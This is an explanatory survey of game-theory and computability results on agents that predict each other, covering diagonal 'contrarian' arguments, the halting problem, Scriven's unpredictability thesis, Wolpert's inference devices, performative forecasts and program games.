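# Computability limits on agents that predict each other's choices

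## Games, programs and three kinds of prediction

Two agents who deal with each other often do better if each can predict what the other will do. When both try at once, each is predicting a choice that depends on the other's prediction. Since the 1950s, logicians, economists and computer scientists have proved theorems about this problem, most of them for agents whose reasoning a computer program could carry out. Several theorems establish limits by showing that, for some pairs of agents, no method of prediction can be right about both and still leave each free to act on what it predicts. Others describe predictions that remain possible, such as probabilistic ones. The limits are also relevant to acausal trade, a proposed kind of cooperation between agents who cannot interact and must rely only on their predictions of each other.

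### Games and equilibrium

A mathematical game consists of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function, which gives each player a number for every combination of strategies. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, set out this format for any finite number of players and assumed that each acts without communicating or collaborating with the others. A player's payoff measures how much she wants an outcome, all things considered, so if she would feel guilty about winning, her payoff for winning already includes the guilt.

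In Matching Pennies, two players each pick heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. The first number in each cell of the table is the first player's payoff.

| | Second plays heads | Second plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| First plays tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given what the other player does or what she believes he will do. An ε-best response comes within a small number ε of that amount. In Matching Pennies, the first player's best response to heads is heads and the second player's is tails, so in every cell of the table one player would have earned more by switching.

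Players can also randomize. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy, and its payoff is the resulting average. Suppose the first player picks heads with probability p. The second player then expects 1 − 2p from heads and 2p − 1 from tails. These are equal only when p is one half. At any other value, the second player can expect a positive payoff by picking the better side. If both toss fair coins, each expects 0 and neither can do better by changing strategy.

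That pair of coin tosses is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. His proof defines a map that takes any combination of mixed strategies and shifts each player's probabilities toward the actions that would have earned her more than her current mix. The map is continuous, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem a continuous map from a set of this shape into itself has at least one fixed point, which it leaves unchanged. At a fixed point, no player has an action that would earn her more than her current mix, so the combination is an equilibrium. Several of the positive results about mutual prediction rely on the same kind of fixed point.

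The other standard example is the donation game. Each player either cooperates, which lowers her own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, or defects, which changes neither payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| You defect | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The game is a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which the mathematician Albert Tucker made up in 1950 for a talk at Stanford's psychology department (Kuhn, Harsanyi et al., *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, 1994). Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does (3 against 2, or 0 against −1), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Predicting the other player's choice does not alone change your best response, which is to defect either way. But prediction matters when his choice depends on what he predicts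 about yours.

Repetition can create that dependence. In a repeated game, the same players meet in every round and see what happened in earlier ones, so a strategy is a rule that fixes an action after every possible history of play. Because payoffs over endless rounds would add up to infinity, game theorists discount them, multiplying a payoff n rounds away by δⁿ, with δ between 0 and 1. Suppose both players follow the rule "cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever". Each earns 2 per round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A player who breaks the rule earns 3 once and nothing afterwards, so following it is a best response whenever δ is at least one third. Defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, as are many other patterns of play. If both players know which round is the last, cooperation fails in every round, because nothing deters defection in the last round, so nothing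 deters it in the round before, and so on back to the first.

### Holmes, Moriarty and the regress

The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the difficulty with a story from Conan Doyle, first in a 1928 book on economic forecasting and again in the 1944 treatise on games he wrote with John von Neumann. Sherlock Holmes has boarded a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent, and he sees Professor Moriarty on the platform as the train pulls out. Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury, and Holmes will die if both men get out at the same station.

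If Moriarty expects Holmes to go on to Dover, he will go to Dover. Holmes can see this, so he gets out at Canterbury. Moriarty can see that too, so he stops at Canterbury, which gives Holmes a reason to stay on the train. The reasoning has no natural stopping point, and a cleverer Holmes gains nothing if Moriarty is equally clever. The title of Koppl and Rosser (2002), *All That I Have to Say Has Already Crossed Your Mind*, comes from what Moriarty tells Holmes in the story. Holmes replies that, in that case, his answer has probably crossed Moriarty's mind.

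Von Neumann and Morgenstern turned the episode into a game with numerical payoffs, which Carter (1988) sets out in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Moriarty gets 100 for catching Holmes at either station, 0 if he goes to Dover while Holmes gets off at Canterbury, and −50 if Holmes reaches Dover without him and escapes abroad. Holmes's payoffs are the negatives of these. In the game's only equilibrium, Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6 and Holmes with probability 0.4. Holmes then expects to lose 40 at Dover (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50) and 40 at Canterbury (0.4 × 100), and Moriarty expects to gain 40 at either station. The chance that they meet is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 percent.

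This pair of strategies ends the regress consistently. If Moriarty works out Holmes's probabilities, Holmes knows he has done so, and Moriarty knows that Holmes knows, neither man has any reason to change his strategy. But these probabilities don't tell either man where the other will get off. In Carter's view, von Neumann and Morgenstern blurred this distinction when they remarked in a footnote that Holmes was as good as 48 percent dead once the train had left. Carter objects that the figure describes Holmes's prospects before the players draw their actions, after which Holmes is either dead or alive.

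Nash defended equilibrium in his doctoral thesis along similar lines. The economist Eric van Damme quoted his argument in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues held at the time of Nash's Nobel award. It holds that a rational prediction of play should be unique, that the players should be able to deduce it and use it, and that knowing it should give none of them a reason to depart from it. Only an equilibrium meets this last requirement. Van Damme added that the argument requires players who really do randomize, who know the game and its solution, and who face a game with only one solution. The repeated donation game fails the last condition. Randomizing is also a problem, because a player in a mixed equilibrium expects the same payoff from each action in her mix and so has no positive reason to use the prescribed proportions. Van Damme also reported that John Harsanyi addressed this problem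 by interpreting a player's mixed strategy as the other players' uncertainty about what she will do.

None of this explains how two people arrive at an equilibrium. Nash's thesis gave a second interpretation, which he called mass action, in which equilibrium is a resting state of behaviour in large populations and nobody needs to deduce anything. For two players who meet once and can rely only on reasoning, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* finds no general justification for expecting equilibrium. If both players are rational and each knows what the other will choose, their choices form an equilibrium in pure strategies, but these players lack that knowledge. One proposal is that each player imagines herself in the other's place and uses her own deliberation to simulate his. The entry reports two criticisms. If the game has several equilibria, players who simulate each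 other may settle on different ones. And to simulate an opponent who is thinking about her, a player has to predict her own choice, which the philosopher Isaac Levi held to be impossible while she is still deliberating about it.

### Programs that contain each other's code

"Simulating" an opponent has an exact meaning if the players are programs. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is a mathematical model of a computer. It has an unlimited tape and a finite table of instructions, each of which fixes what to write, which way to move along the tape, and which instruction comes next. The machine either halts, leaving its output on the tape, or runs forever. Every ordinary computer program has an equivalent Turing machine, and writers on the subject use "program" and "Turing machine" more or less interchangeably. A function is computable if some program halts with the right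 value on every input.

A universal Turing machine takes the text of any other program as input and runs it step by step. A predictor can therefore run its opponent's program to see what it does. However, Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever halt. This is called the halting problem. The difficulty is in establishing that a program will never halt. If a program does halt, running it long enough will show this, but a program that hasn't halted after a million steps might still halt later.

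Two programs in a game can have each other's full text. They can't both store it as a literal copy, because the copy inside the first program would contain a copy of the first program, which would contain another copy of the second, and so on without end. The logician Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem shows that they don't need to. For any computable procedure that takes a program's text and some further input, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. To write such a program, a programmer stores one piece of text and uses it twice, once as instructions and once as data. An English sentence can do the same: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Following this instruction reproduces the whole sentence.

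The technique also works for pairs of programs that refer to each other's source code. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses it to write an agent that chooses between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar bill, together with a small program for the world that pays it. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) has two such programs play Matching Pennies with unlimited computing power. Both are deterministic, so each plays either heads or tails. They cannot both predict correctly and act on their predictions, because the loser would have foreseen the loss and switched. If each tries to predict by running the other's code, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, and neither ever plays. Holmes faces the same regress on the train to Dover, but he can get off somewhere without resolving it, while a program makes a choice only if its code leads to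 one. Improving the predictor cannot remove the problem altogether, because any predicting program can be used to build an opponent that it fails to predict.

### What a predictor has to go on, and what counts as success

The programs in that example can read each other's code, so the only difficulty is working out what that code will do. Computer scientists study this setting as the program game, in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's source code and then chooses an action.

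People who play a game repeatedly can't inspect an opponent's rule, but they can see his past moves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1993 theorem of Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about players who start with beliefs about each other's strategies, revise them by the rules of probability after each round, and always choose what looks best. Over enough rounds, their forecasts of future play come arbitrarily close to the true probabilities, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium. They need not know anything about each other's payoffs or rationality. The theorem puts a condition on the starting beliefs, and much of the later argument is about whether players who optimize can be expected to meet it.

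An agent may also have to predict without any contact, when it has neither the opponent's code nor a history of play and no signal passes in either direction. Holmes and Moriarty come close to this once the trains are moving, since each has to rely on what he knows about how the other reasons. Acausal trade also belongs here. An agent might in principle reconstruct the other's program by reasoning alone and then analyse it as if it had been given the code, but it would first have to identify the right program.

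Predictions can also be judged by different standards. The most demanding is to name the exact action. A weaker one is to give the right probability. If an opponent chooses by tossing a fair coin, nobody can reliably name the action, but a forecast of one half for heads is correct. For a deterministic program the two standards are equivalent, because the right probability is always 0 or 1.

Calibration is a still weaker requirement. A forecaster is calibrated if, for each p, the event happens in about a fraction p of the cases where she forecasts p. Correct probabilities produce calibration over a long run, but a calibrated forecaster can still give wrong probabilities. For example, if an opponent in Matching Pennies alternates heads and tails forever, a forecaster who gives heads a probability of one half before every round is calibrated, because heads comes up half the time, but her probability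 is wrong in every round.

The theorems about mutual prediction are mostly compatible, because they concern different settings and standards of prediction. The argument about two programs playing Matching Pennies rules out predicting the exact action when both players can read each other's programs and react. It leaves open whether a player can learn the right probabilities from experience, which is hard for other reasons when she is also trying to win. A forecaster who may randomize can be calibrated even against an opponent who is trying to spoil the forecasts, and players who respond to calibrated forecasts approach a correlated equilibrium, a looser condition than Nash equilibrium. But calibration may do little to help a player win. If her opponent alternates between heads and tails, a forecaster who always announces a probability of one half and chooses her move by tossing a coin wins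 about half her rounds, though she could have won nearly all of them by looking at his previous penny.

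## No program can predict every agent that reacts to it

Suppose someone claims that a program P is a universal predictor. P takes the text of any program that chooses between heads and tails, and prints a prediction of that program's choice. A programmer can refute the claim by writing a contrarian, an agent C that does the opposite of whatever P predicts it will do. C works in three steps.

1. C obtains its own text, by the method of Kleene's recursion theorem.
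2. C runs P on that text and waits for the answer.
3. If P prints heads, C plays tails. If P prints tails, C plays heads.

If P prints heads or tails when given C's text, C plays the other side and P is wrong. If P runs forever, or stops without naming a side, it has made no prediction. Either way, P fails to predict C. This kind of proof is called a diagonal argument. It shows that no method covers every case, because any proposed method can be used to build a case on which it fails.

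The proof holds however P works, for example by simulating other programs, searching their text for patterns or proving theorems about them. A programmer could add a special rule to P that makes it predict C correctly, but the amended program would fail to predict a new contrarian built from it.

If P always answers, C always plays, and anyone can learn C's move by running it. A one-line program that prints "tails" may predict C perfectly, but no single program can predict every program correctly. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses the same construction. The proof doesn't support the paper's conclusion that, if everything physically accessible about an agent is computable, part of its mind can be considered extra-physical, because C is an ordinary program that other programs can predict.

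### Turing's halting proof

Turing's proof that no program solves the halting problem has the same structure. *Undecidability everywhere?* (Svozil, 2018) presents it in terms of prediction. Suppose a routine called PREDICT always answers correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. An agent A reads the text of some program B and uses PREDICT to check whether B halts when given its own text as input. A then loops forever if PREDICT answers that B halts, and halts if PREDICT answers that B runs forever. When A reads its own text, it therefore does the opposite of PREDICT's answer, so PREDICT is wrong about A and no such routine can exist.

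In Turing's proof, the behaviour that A reverses is halting, and PREDICT is assumed to always answer. P can also fail by never answering. For example, a predictor could run the program it is given and print whatever that program plays. It never makes a false prediction, because it answers only after the program has moved. But when it is given its own contrarian, C, it runs C, which runs the predictor on C, which runs C again, and so on without ever reaching an answer. A routine that recognized every endless run would fix this, but Turing's theorem shows that no such routine exists.

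*On limitations of learning algorithms in competitive environments* (Klimenko and Klimenko, 2020) uses a game to derive Turing's theorem that the halting problem is undecidable. Two programs receive each other's source code and then choose strategies in a game where every strategy loses to some other, as in rock-paper-scissors. No program can beat every opponent, because an opponent can run it, see which strategy it picks, and choose one that defeats it. But if a program could decide whether any other program halts, it could be used to write one that beats every opponent. That program would first test whether its opponent halts. If the opponent doesn't halt, the program would demonstrate this and claim the win. Otherwise, it would run the opponent to the end and choose a strategy that defeats the opponent's. Since no program can beat every opponent, no program can decide halting.

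Svozil explains why setting a time limit does not avoid the difficulty. Among the programs of at most n bits that halt, one runs longest. A predictor that knew this longest time could simulate any program of at most n bits until then and conclude that a program still running would never stop. But the longest time grows faster than any computable function of n, so no program can work out, for every n, how long to wait.

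### Two players who predict each other

In Matching Pennies, a player who only wants to win behaves like the contrarian, so two players can't both predict correctly and act on their predictions. The economist Ken Binmore used this conflict to argue that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

Two programs that simulate each other can get stuck in an endless regress even when their interests don't conflict and each would benefit from being predicted correctly. In the donation game, suppose each program simulates the other and then copies its action. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be consistent with the programs' rules, but the programs reach neither because neither simulation ever finishes. Programs can avoid this regress by sometimes acting without simulating, or by using proofs about each other's code.

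Stopping the simulation after a fixed number of steps also ends the regress, but it can let the other player win at Matching Pennies. If the first player's program stops simulating after a million steps and plays heads, the second player's program can run it for all of those steps, find that it plays heads, and win by playing tails.

### What the contrarian needs

The contrarian argument works only if C can obtain the prediction, has time to act on it, has at least two actions, and is disposed to do something other than what P predicts. If any of these conditions fails, correct prediction may be possible.

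A predictor can be right about a contrarian who doesn't learn her forecast until after he acts. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) imagines Alice predicting Bob. She can't tell him the prediction in advance, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open after he acts, or send him a cryptographic commitment, an encoded message that he can't read until she releases the key. Either would prove to Bob that she had known what he would do. But sealing the envelope doesn't help if Bob has Alice's program, her data and enough time, because he can run the program and find out what she wrote.

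Suppose Bob's program has to choose within 1,000 steps. If Alice's predictor answers in 500, Bob can run it and still have time to reverse the answer. If it takes 2,000, he can't finish running it and has to choose some other way. With Bob's code, Alice can then simulate all 1,000 of his steps and see what he chooses. Aaronson argues that she needs only slightly more computing power than Bob, citing the time hierarchy theorem. Some program that takes about n^2.0001 steps can simulate every program that takes n² steps, where n is the length of the input. The theorem only rules out doing this in significantly fewer than n² steps. Alice and Bob can't both have more computing power than the other, so only one of them can predict the other this way.

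Stronger kinds of computer do not change this. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program halts. If Alice has one and Bob doesn't, she can ask whether his program halts and, if it does, run it to see what he plays. If Bob has one too, his program can use it, and the oracle's answers do not cover programs that consult it. Fallenstein and colleagues make this point about two players in Matching Pennies. Bob can run Alice's predictor, including its questions to the oracle, and do the opposite of what it predicts, just as C did. An oracle that does answer questions about programs consulting it has to randomize some answers.

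The contrarian needs **at least two actions**, because an agent with only one is trivial to predict. With more than two, the contrarian becomes harder for an onlooker to predict as well. The philosopher Michael Scriven called such an agent "contrapredictive". His *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) points out that someone who overhears the prediction knows only that the contrarian will avoid that action. If there are two actions, that leaves one, but if there are a hundred, it leaves 99. An agent with n actions can defy at most n − 1 different predictions at once, so Bob can't prove both Alice and Carol wrong if one says heads and the other says tails.

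**Wanting to mismatch.** Scriven stated this condition in terms of payoffs. Suppose each action has a value to the agent when it is predicted, and he gains a fixed bonus for doing something unpredicted. He is a contrarian if the bonus exceeds the difference in value between his best and worst actions. If he has two actions worth 8 and 5, a bonus of 4 will make him abandon the better one whenever someone predicts it, but a bonus of 2 will not. In a donation game played once, a player who cares only about the stated payoffs defects whatever anyone announces, so a prediction of defection stays correct after it is published. An agent who likes to conform is even easier to predict, because he does whatever is announced.

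### Can both sides have enough time?

Scriven meant his argument to apply to people. A predictor tries to infer someone's choice from a body of information. The chooser has the same information, can work out everything that follows from it before he has to choose, and wants to avoid being predicted. He can therefore infer whatever the predictor infers and do something else. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false prediction or none at all. He thought this went further than the familiar point that announcing a forecast can change what people do. A psychologist can avoid that effect by keeping her forecast secret, but secrecy doesn't help here because the information doesn't imply a true prediction.

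He thought a contrarian's choice can be explained exactly afterwards, even though nobody with the same information as the contrarian could have inferred it in advance, and he did not conclude that human choices lack causes. He compared the result to Gödel's theorem. A stronger formal system proves more formulas but leaves new ones unprovable. Similarly, knowing more about a person makes new predictions possible, but sharing that knowledge with the person makes others impossible.

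One objection was that a person could not defy a prediction made by someone who knew everything about him. Scriven replied with an experiment in which someone guesses aloud whether a person will turn his head left or right, and the person turns it the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that no guess matched is 1 in 1,024, so the person has almost certainly defied at least one such prediction. The experiment is good evidence that a person can defy predictions he hears, but it doesn't show that he could have calculated them himself.

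In 1966, David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson challenged this last step in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*. They accept that the predictor and the chooser might both have perfect knowledge and make no mistakes, but the argument also requires both to have enough time to calculate. If the predictor runs out of time, her failure shows only that she needed more. If the chooser runs out of time, he never learns the prediction and may well do what she predicted. Scriven had assumed that some pair of time limits would be enough for both, an assumption Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise.

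Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that the predictor and the chooser could both have enough time to finish their calculations. The amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Suppose each needs at least one step more than the other has. If the predictor has p steps and the chooser has c, then both finish only if p ≥ c + 1 and c ≥ p + 1, which no numbers satisfy. Lewis and Richardson thought ordinary language hid this problem. The predictor could have enough time against any given chooser, and a chooser could have enough against any given predictor, but it does not follow that both could have enough against each other.

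Scriven might have replied by imagining a chooser with no time limit, who waits until he has either copied the prediction or found that the predictor can't finish. But then the predictor could have no time limit either. Neither would ever stop unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson denied that such endless calculation is possible even in principle. Two programs that simulate each other are in the same position as this chooser and predictor.

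The contrarian proof supports Lewis and Richardson. It shows that every predictor fails against some agent, but building that agent requires knowing the predictor and allowing enough time to run it. The proof doesn't produce one agent that defeats every predictor, and no agent that halts could do so, because some program predicts it correctly by running it to the end.

However, their objection applies only when the chooser has to calculate the prediction. If the predictor must announce it before the chooser moves, the chooser needs hardly any time. A program that reads the announcement and does the opposite will prove any predictor wrong, however powerful. A silent onlooker may still be able to predict both the announcement and the response. So although Scriven considered announced predictions the less interesting case, his stronger claim is correct for them.

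### Wolpert's inference devices

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) presents a version of the two-player contradiction that doesn't mention programs or computing time. It starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is anything in that universe with a setup and a yes-or-no answer, both of which depend on the history. The setup includes the question under consideration. Examples include a scientist with a telescope and a computer programmed to forecast the weather.

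A device infers a quantity if it has a setup for each possible value such that, in every history with that setup, the device answers yes if the quantity has that value and no if it doesn't. Wolpert (2017) shows in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* that this definition covers prediction and observation, and reports that it also covers memory and control.

Suppose two devices could each infer the other's answer. The first could be set up to answer "Does the second device answer yes?", and the two answers would agree in every history with that setup. The second could be set up to answer "Does the first device answer no?", and the two answers would differ in every history with that setup. If any history contained both setups, the answers would have to both agree and differ. So the devices can't both infer each other's answers, for the same reason that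 two players in Matching Pennies can't both predict and win.

The theorem assumes that every setup of one device can occur with every setup of the other, and it requires each device to be right in every history with the relevant setup. Wolpert notes that the theorem would hold even in a finite universe without chaos, and for devices more powerful than any Turing machine. Neither device needs to refer to itself. A single device also can't infer its own answer, because a setup for "Is my answer no?" would have to produce yes exactly when the answer was no. Wolpert argues that, in this limited sense, Laplace was wrong to claim that someone with complete knowledge of the present could predict the whole future without error.

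Wolpert rules out two devices that can each infer the other's answer however the other is set up. One device can still have this ability if the other lacks it. Two devices can also answer particular questions about each other correctly. For example, if each must answer whether the other answers yes, both can answer yes and be right. If something in their shared past ensured that their questions always matched, the assumption about setups would fail and the contradiction would not arise. Wolpert also extends the theory to devices that make errors, with a result about the product of two devices' error probabilities that resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

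### Public forecasts that come true

An announced prediction can still be correct if people don't react by doing the exact opposite. In 1954, two social science papers examined whether a forecaster could publish a prediction that changed people's behaviour and still have it come true. The economists Grunberg and Modigliani wrote one, *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote the other, on election forecasts.

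*Performative Prediction* (2023) restates their answer with a response function R, where R(y) is the outcome that follows if the forecaster publishes y. A correct forecast is a fixed point, a value for which R(y) = y. If y and R(y) are fractions between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, there is always at least one fixed point. The graph of R is then an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. It starts on or above the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal somewhere. At that point the outcome equals the forecast. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion for forecasts of several quantities at once.

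Suppose a candidate would get 60 percent of the vote if pollsters published a forecast of 50 percent. Some supporters stay at home if she seems sure to win, so each extra point in the forecast costs her a quarter of a point. If the forecast is y percent, her vote is

R(y) = 60 − 0.25(y − 50) = 72.5 − 0.25y.

A forecast of 60 percent is wrong, because publishing it reduces her vote to 57.5 percent. The correct forecast y equals the vote she gets after the pollsters publish it, so y = 72.5 − 0.25y, which gives y = 58 percent.

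Scriven pointed out that voters might react more suddenly. Suppose that 15 percent of the electorate will desert the candidate if, and only if, a forecast predicts that she will win. She then gets 60 percent of the vote after any forecast of 50 percent or less, and 45 percent after any higher forecast.

| Published forecast (%) | Vote with a gradual reaction (%) | Vote with a sudden reaction (%) |
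|---|---|---|
| 45 | 61.25 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 55 | 58.75 | 45 |
| 58 | 58 | 45 |
| 60 | 57.5 | 45 |

With the sudden reaction, no forecast is correct. If only 5 percent deserted her, a forecast of 55 percent would come true, because she would still win. Scriven thought jumps like this were plausible in real elections, since a forecast changes from defeat to victory at 50 percent.

Even when the reaction is continuous, a small error in the forecast can make it wrong about the winner. Suppose her vote falls steadily from 60 to 45 percent as the forecast rises from 49 to 51, instead of all at once. There is now a correct forecast, at about 50.3 percent. But if the pollsters publish 50.5, an error of a fifth of a point, she gets 48.75 percent and loses the election they predicted she would win.

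The gradual reaction in the table is easier to handle because the vote changes by less than the forecast does. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) notes that reactions of this kind have exactly one correct forecast, but shows that a forecaster may prefer to publish a different one, even if her pay follows a scoring rule that normally rewards honesty. Suppose the formula above gave the percentage chance of an event, and she paid a penalty equal to the squared error of her forecast. The correct forecast would still be 58 percent, with an expected penalty of 0.2436. Publishing about 56.7 percent instead would make the event slightly more likely and therefore slightly easier to predict, which would lower her expected penalty to 0.2433.

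The forecaster also needs to know how people will react. Scriven argued that Simon's pollster succeeds because he knows, and the voters don't, how they would have voted without a forecast and how a forecast will change their votes. A rich contrarian could commission the same poll, work out the forecast and alter the exact result. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a model of markets under uncertainty and found that, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

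A contrarian's reaction to a definite prediction of heads or tails has no fixed point, because it swaps the two. Probabilities make a fixed point possible, but only for some reactions. Scriven claimed that a contrarian could falsify statistical predictions just as easily, for instance by choosing an action (100 − r) percent of the time when the forecast is r percent. This works for every forecast except 50 percent, which comes true. To falsify that forecast too, the contrarian would need a discontinuous rule, such as always playing heads if the forecast for heads is 50 percent or less and always playing tails if it is higher.

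*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids the need for continuity by changing what counts as accurate. It proves that a forecaster can always make accurate predictions efficiently, however the predictions affect events. The proof uses outcome indistinguishability, which roughly requires that a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random from the forecast probabilities. A forecaster can meet this standard without naming each outcome in advance. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts are often undesirable, since a prediction can be accurate partly because it helped cause a bad result.

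## Binmore's critique of perfect rationality

Binmore criticized the idea of a perfectly rational player, who finds her best response however much reasoning it takes. Game theorists relied on this player without agreeing on what she would do. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), Binmore remarked that one could easily name at least ten rival definitions of equilibrium for games played in several moves, each with a serious claim to be the right one. He held that the right definition depends on how the players reach equilibrium.

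In eductive play, players reach an equilibrium by reasoning about the game and about each other, as Holmes and Moriarty try to do. In evolutive play, they reach it by adjustment, such as trial and error, imitation or natural selection, and nobody has to understand why the result is stable. Nash's mass-action interpretation of equilibrium is evolutive.

The critique applies to eductive play, in which players reason their way to an equilibrium. A theory of such play has to include the reasoning, so the second part of Binmore's paper (1988) explores what it would take to model rational players as computing machines. The usual justification is Church's thesis, the widely accepted claim that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules. A perfectly rational machine would have to answer every relevant question about every opponent, including what the opponent will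 do, and the contrarian proof shows that no machine can do this.

### Players who read each other's rules

Rubinstein (1998) formalizes the argument in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Each player uses a decision procedure, a program that takes the text of the other player's procedure as input and returns an action. In Binmore's phrase, the opponent's type is "written on his forehead". A procedure is optimal if it returns a best response to the opponent's action, whatever procedure the opponent uses.

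Rubinstein explains why the procedures have to be programs rather than arbitrary rules. Suppose there are N possible players, and each chooses between two actions depending on whom she faces. There are 2^N ways of assigning an action to each opponent, which is more than N even if N is infinite, so some of these rules belong to no player. Programs avoid this problem because each has a finite text that another program can take as input.

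Suppose a procedure D for the first player in Matching Pennies, who wins if the choices match, always returns an answer. The contrarian E built from D runs D on E's own text and plays the other side, so D loses to E, although the opposite choice would have won. The same method defeats any such procedure for the second player, using an opponent that plays the side the procedure returns.

E plays the same side whoever its opponent is, so it behaves exactly like a one-line program that always plays heads, or one that always plays tails. D still picks the wrong side. Tossing a coin would reduce D's expected loss to 0 but would not be optimal, because D would earn 1 by playing the same side as E.

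This construction works in any game where the player's best action depends on what the opponent does. In the donation game, defecting is best whatever the opponent does, so a program that always defects is optimal without reading anything.

### When a program never answers

A program may also run forever, and the rules of a game don't specify what happens then. Rubinstein gives each player a default action, which the player takes if their program runs forever or prints something other than an action. The choice of default can determine whether an optimal procedure exists.

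His main example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want their choices to match but each prefers a different match.

| | Second plays a | Second plays b |
|---|---|---|
| First plays a | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First plays b | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose both players take action b by default if their programs run forever. The first player can use a program that obtains its own text, runs the opponent's program on that text, and returns the resulting action. If the opponent's program halts, the players' actions match. If it runs forever, hers does too, so both players take b and still match. Her program is therefore optimal.

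If her default is a and his is b, this no longer works. He can use a contrarian program that runs hers and returns the action that doesn't match hers. If her program halts, their choices differ. If it doesn't, his doesn't either, and both players take their default actions, which also differ. She can do the same to him, so neither player has an optimal procedure, even though the game has two pure-strategy equilibria.

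The same reasoning changes the result for Matching Pennies. If both defaults are heads, a program that copies the opponent's action always wins for the first player, so she has an optimal procedure and the second player has none. If the defaults differ, the second player has an optimal procedure and the first has none. The claim that neither player has an optimal procedure therefore holds only if every procedure must return an answer. With defaults, one player has an optimal procedure, and which player it is depends on an arbitrary convention about computations that never end.

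Rubinstein also gives a game with a single equilibrium, in which both players choose a.

| | Second plays a | Second plays b |
|---|---|---|
| First plays a | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First plays b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First plays c | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

Each player plays b by default if their program doesn't halt. The first player's best response is a if the second player plays a, and c if he plays b. Since b is never her best response, an optimal program would always have to halt and return a or c. But a contrarian second player can then run her program to the end, play b if it returns a, and play a if it returns c. Her choice is wrong in both cases, so she has no optimal program.

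However, the contrarian in this game acts against his own interests. He earns more from *a* than from *b* whatever she does. When she plays *a*, he plays *b* and gets 2, but he would have got 3 by playing *a*. An opponent who cared only about the stated payoffs would always play *a*, and she could safely play *a* without reading his program.

### Restricting the opponents

This suggests that a rational player might only need to respond well to other rational players. Anderlini (1990) considered that possibility in *Some Notes on Church's Thesis and the Theory of Games*. He studied Turing machines that receive all the relevant information as input and then play a game, and proved that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. The result still holds if only machines that optimize economically are allowed.

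Excluding irrational opponents may not be enough. In Matching Pennies, E wins by defying D, so E's action is a best response to D's. A ban on self-defeating play would therefore not exclude E, though it would exclude the contrarian in the last table's game.

Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, restricted the games as well as the opponents. His players use computable algorithms, which are common knowledge between them. They can act rationally if they face only a natural class of solvable games and only opponents whose algorithms are rational, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Canning found that rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain requires a particular solution algorithm, and no algorithm is rational on all of them.

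The Battle of the Sexes illustrates what choosing a domain involves. Suppose one program plays a when it meets a copy of itself, and another plays b when it meets its own copy. Each is a best response to its copy. If the two programs meet, exactly one of them has to switch to the other's action for them to coordinate, and a programmer could add a rule about which one switches. But that rule would choose between the game's two equilibria. Players with compatible algorithms have in effect already settled which equilibrium to play, which their reasoning was supposed to establish.

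### Does a rational player need to be right about everyone?

In an equilibrium, each program only has to be a best response to the other. Two programs that always play a in the Battle of the Sexes meet this condition, as do two programs that toss fair coins in Matching Pennies. None of these programs is optimal against every opponent. "Always play a" does badly against "always play b", and a program that tosses a fair coin doesn't take advantage of an opponent that always plays heads. So Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium is consistent with there being no procedure that is optimal against every opponent.

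Rubinstein points out that reading an opponent's algorithm is also a stronger kind of knowledge than equilibrium requires. Players only need to know how the others behave, which they might learn by watching a steady pattern of play. He doubts that the nonexistence of an always-rational machine justifies studying bounded rationality, the limits on how well people reason. In his view, the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, machine size, and the ability to compute and observe.

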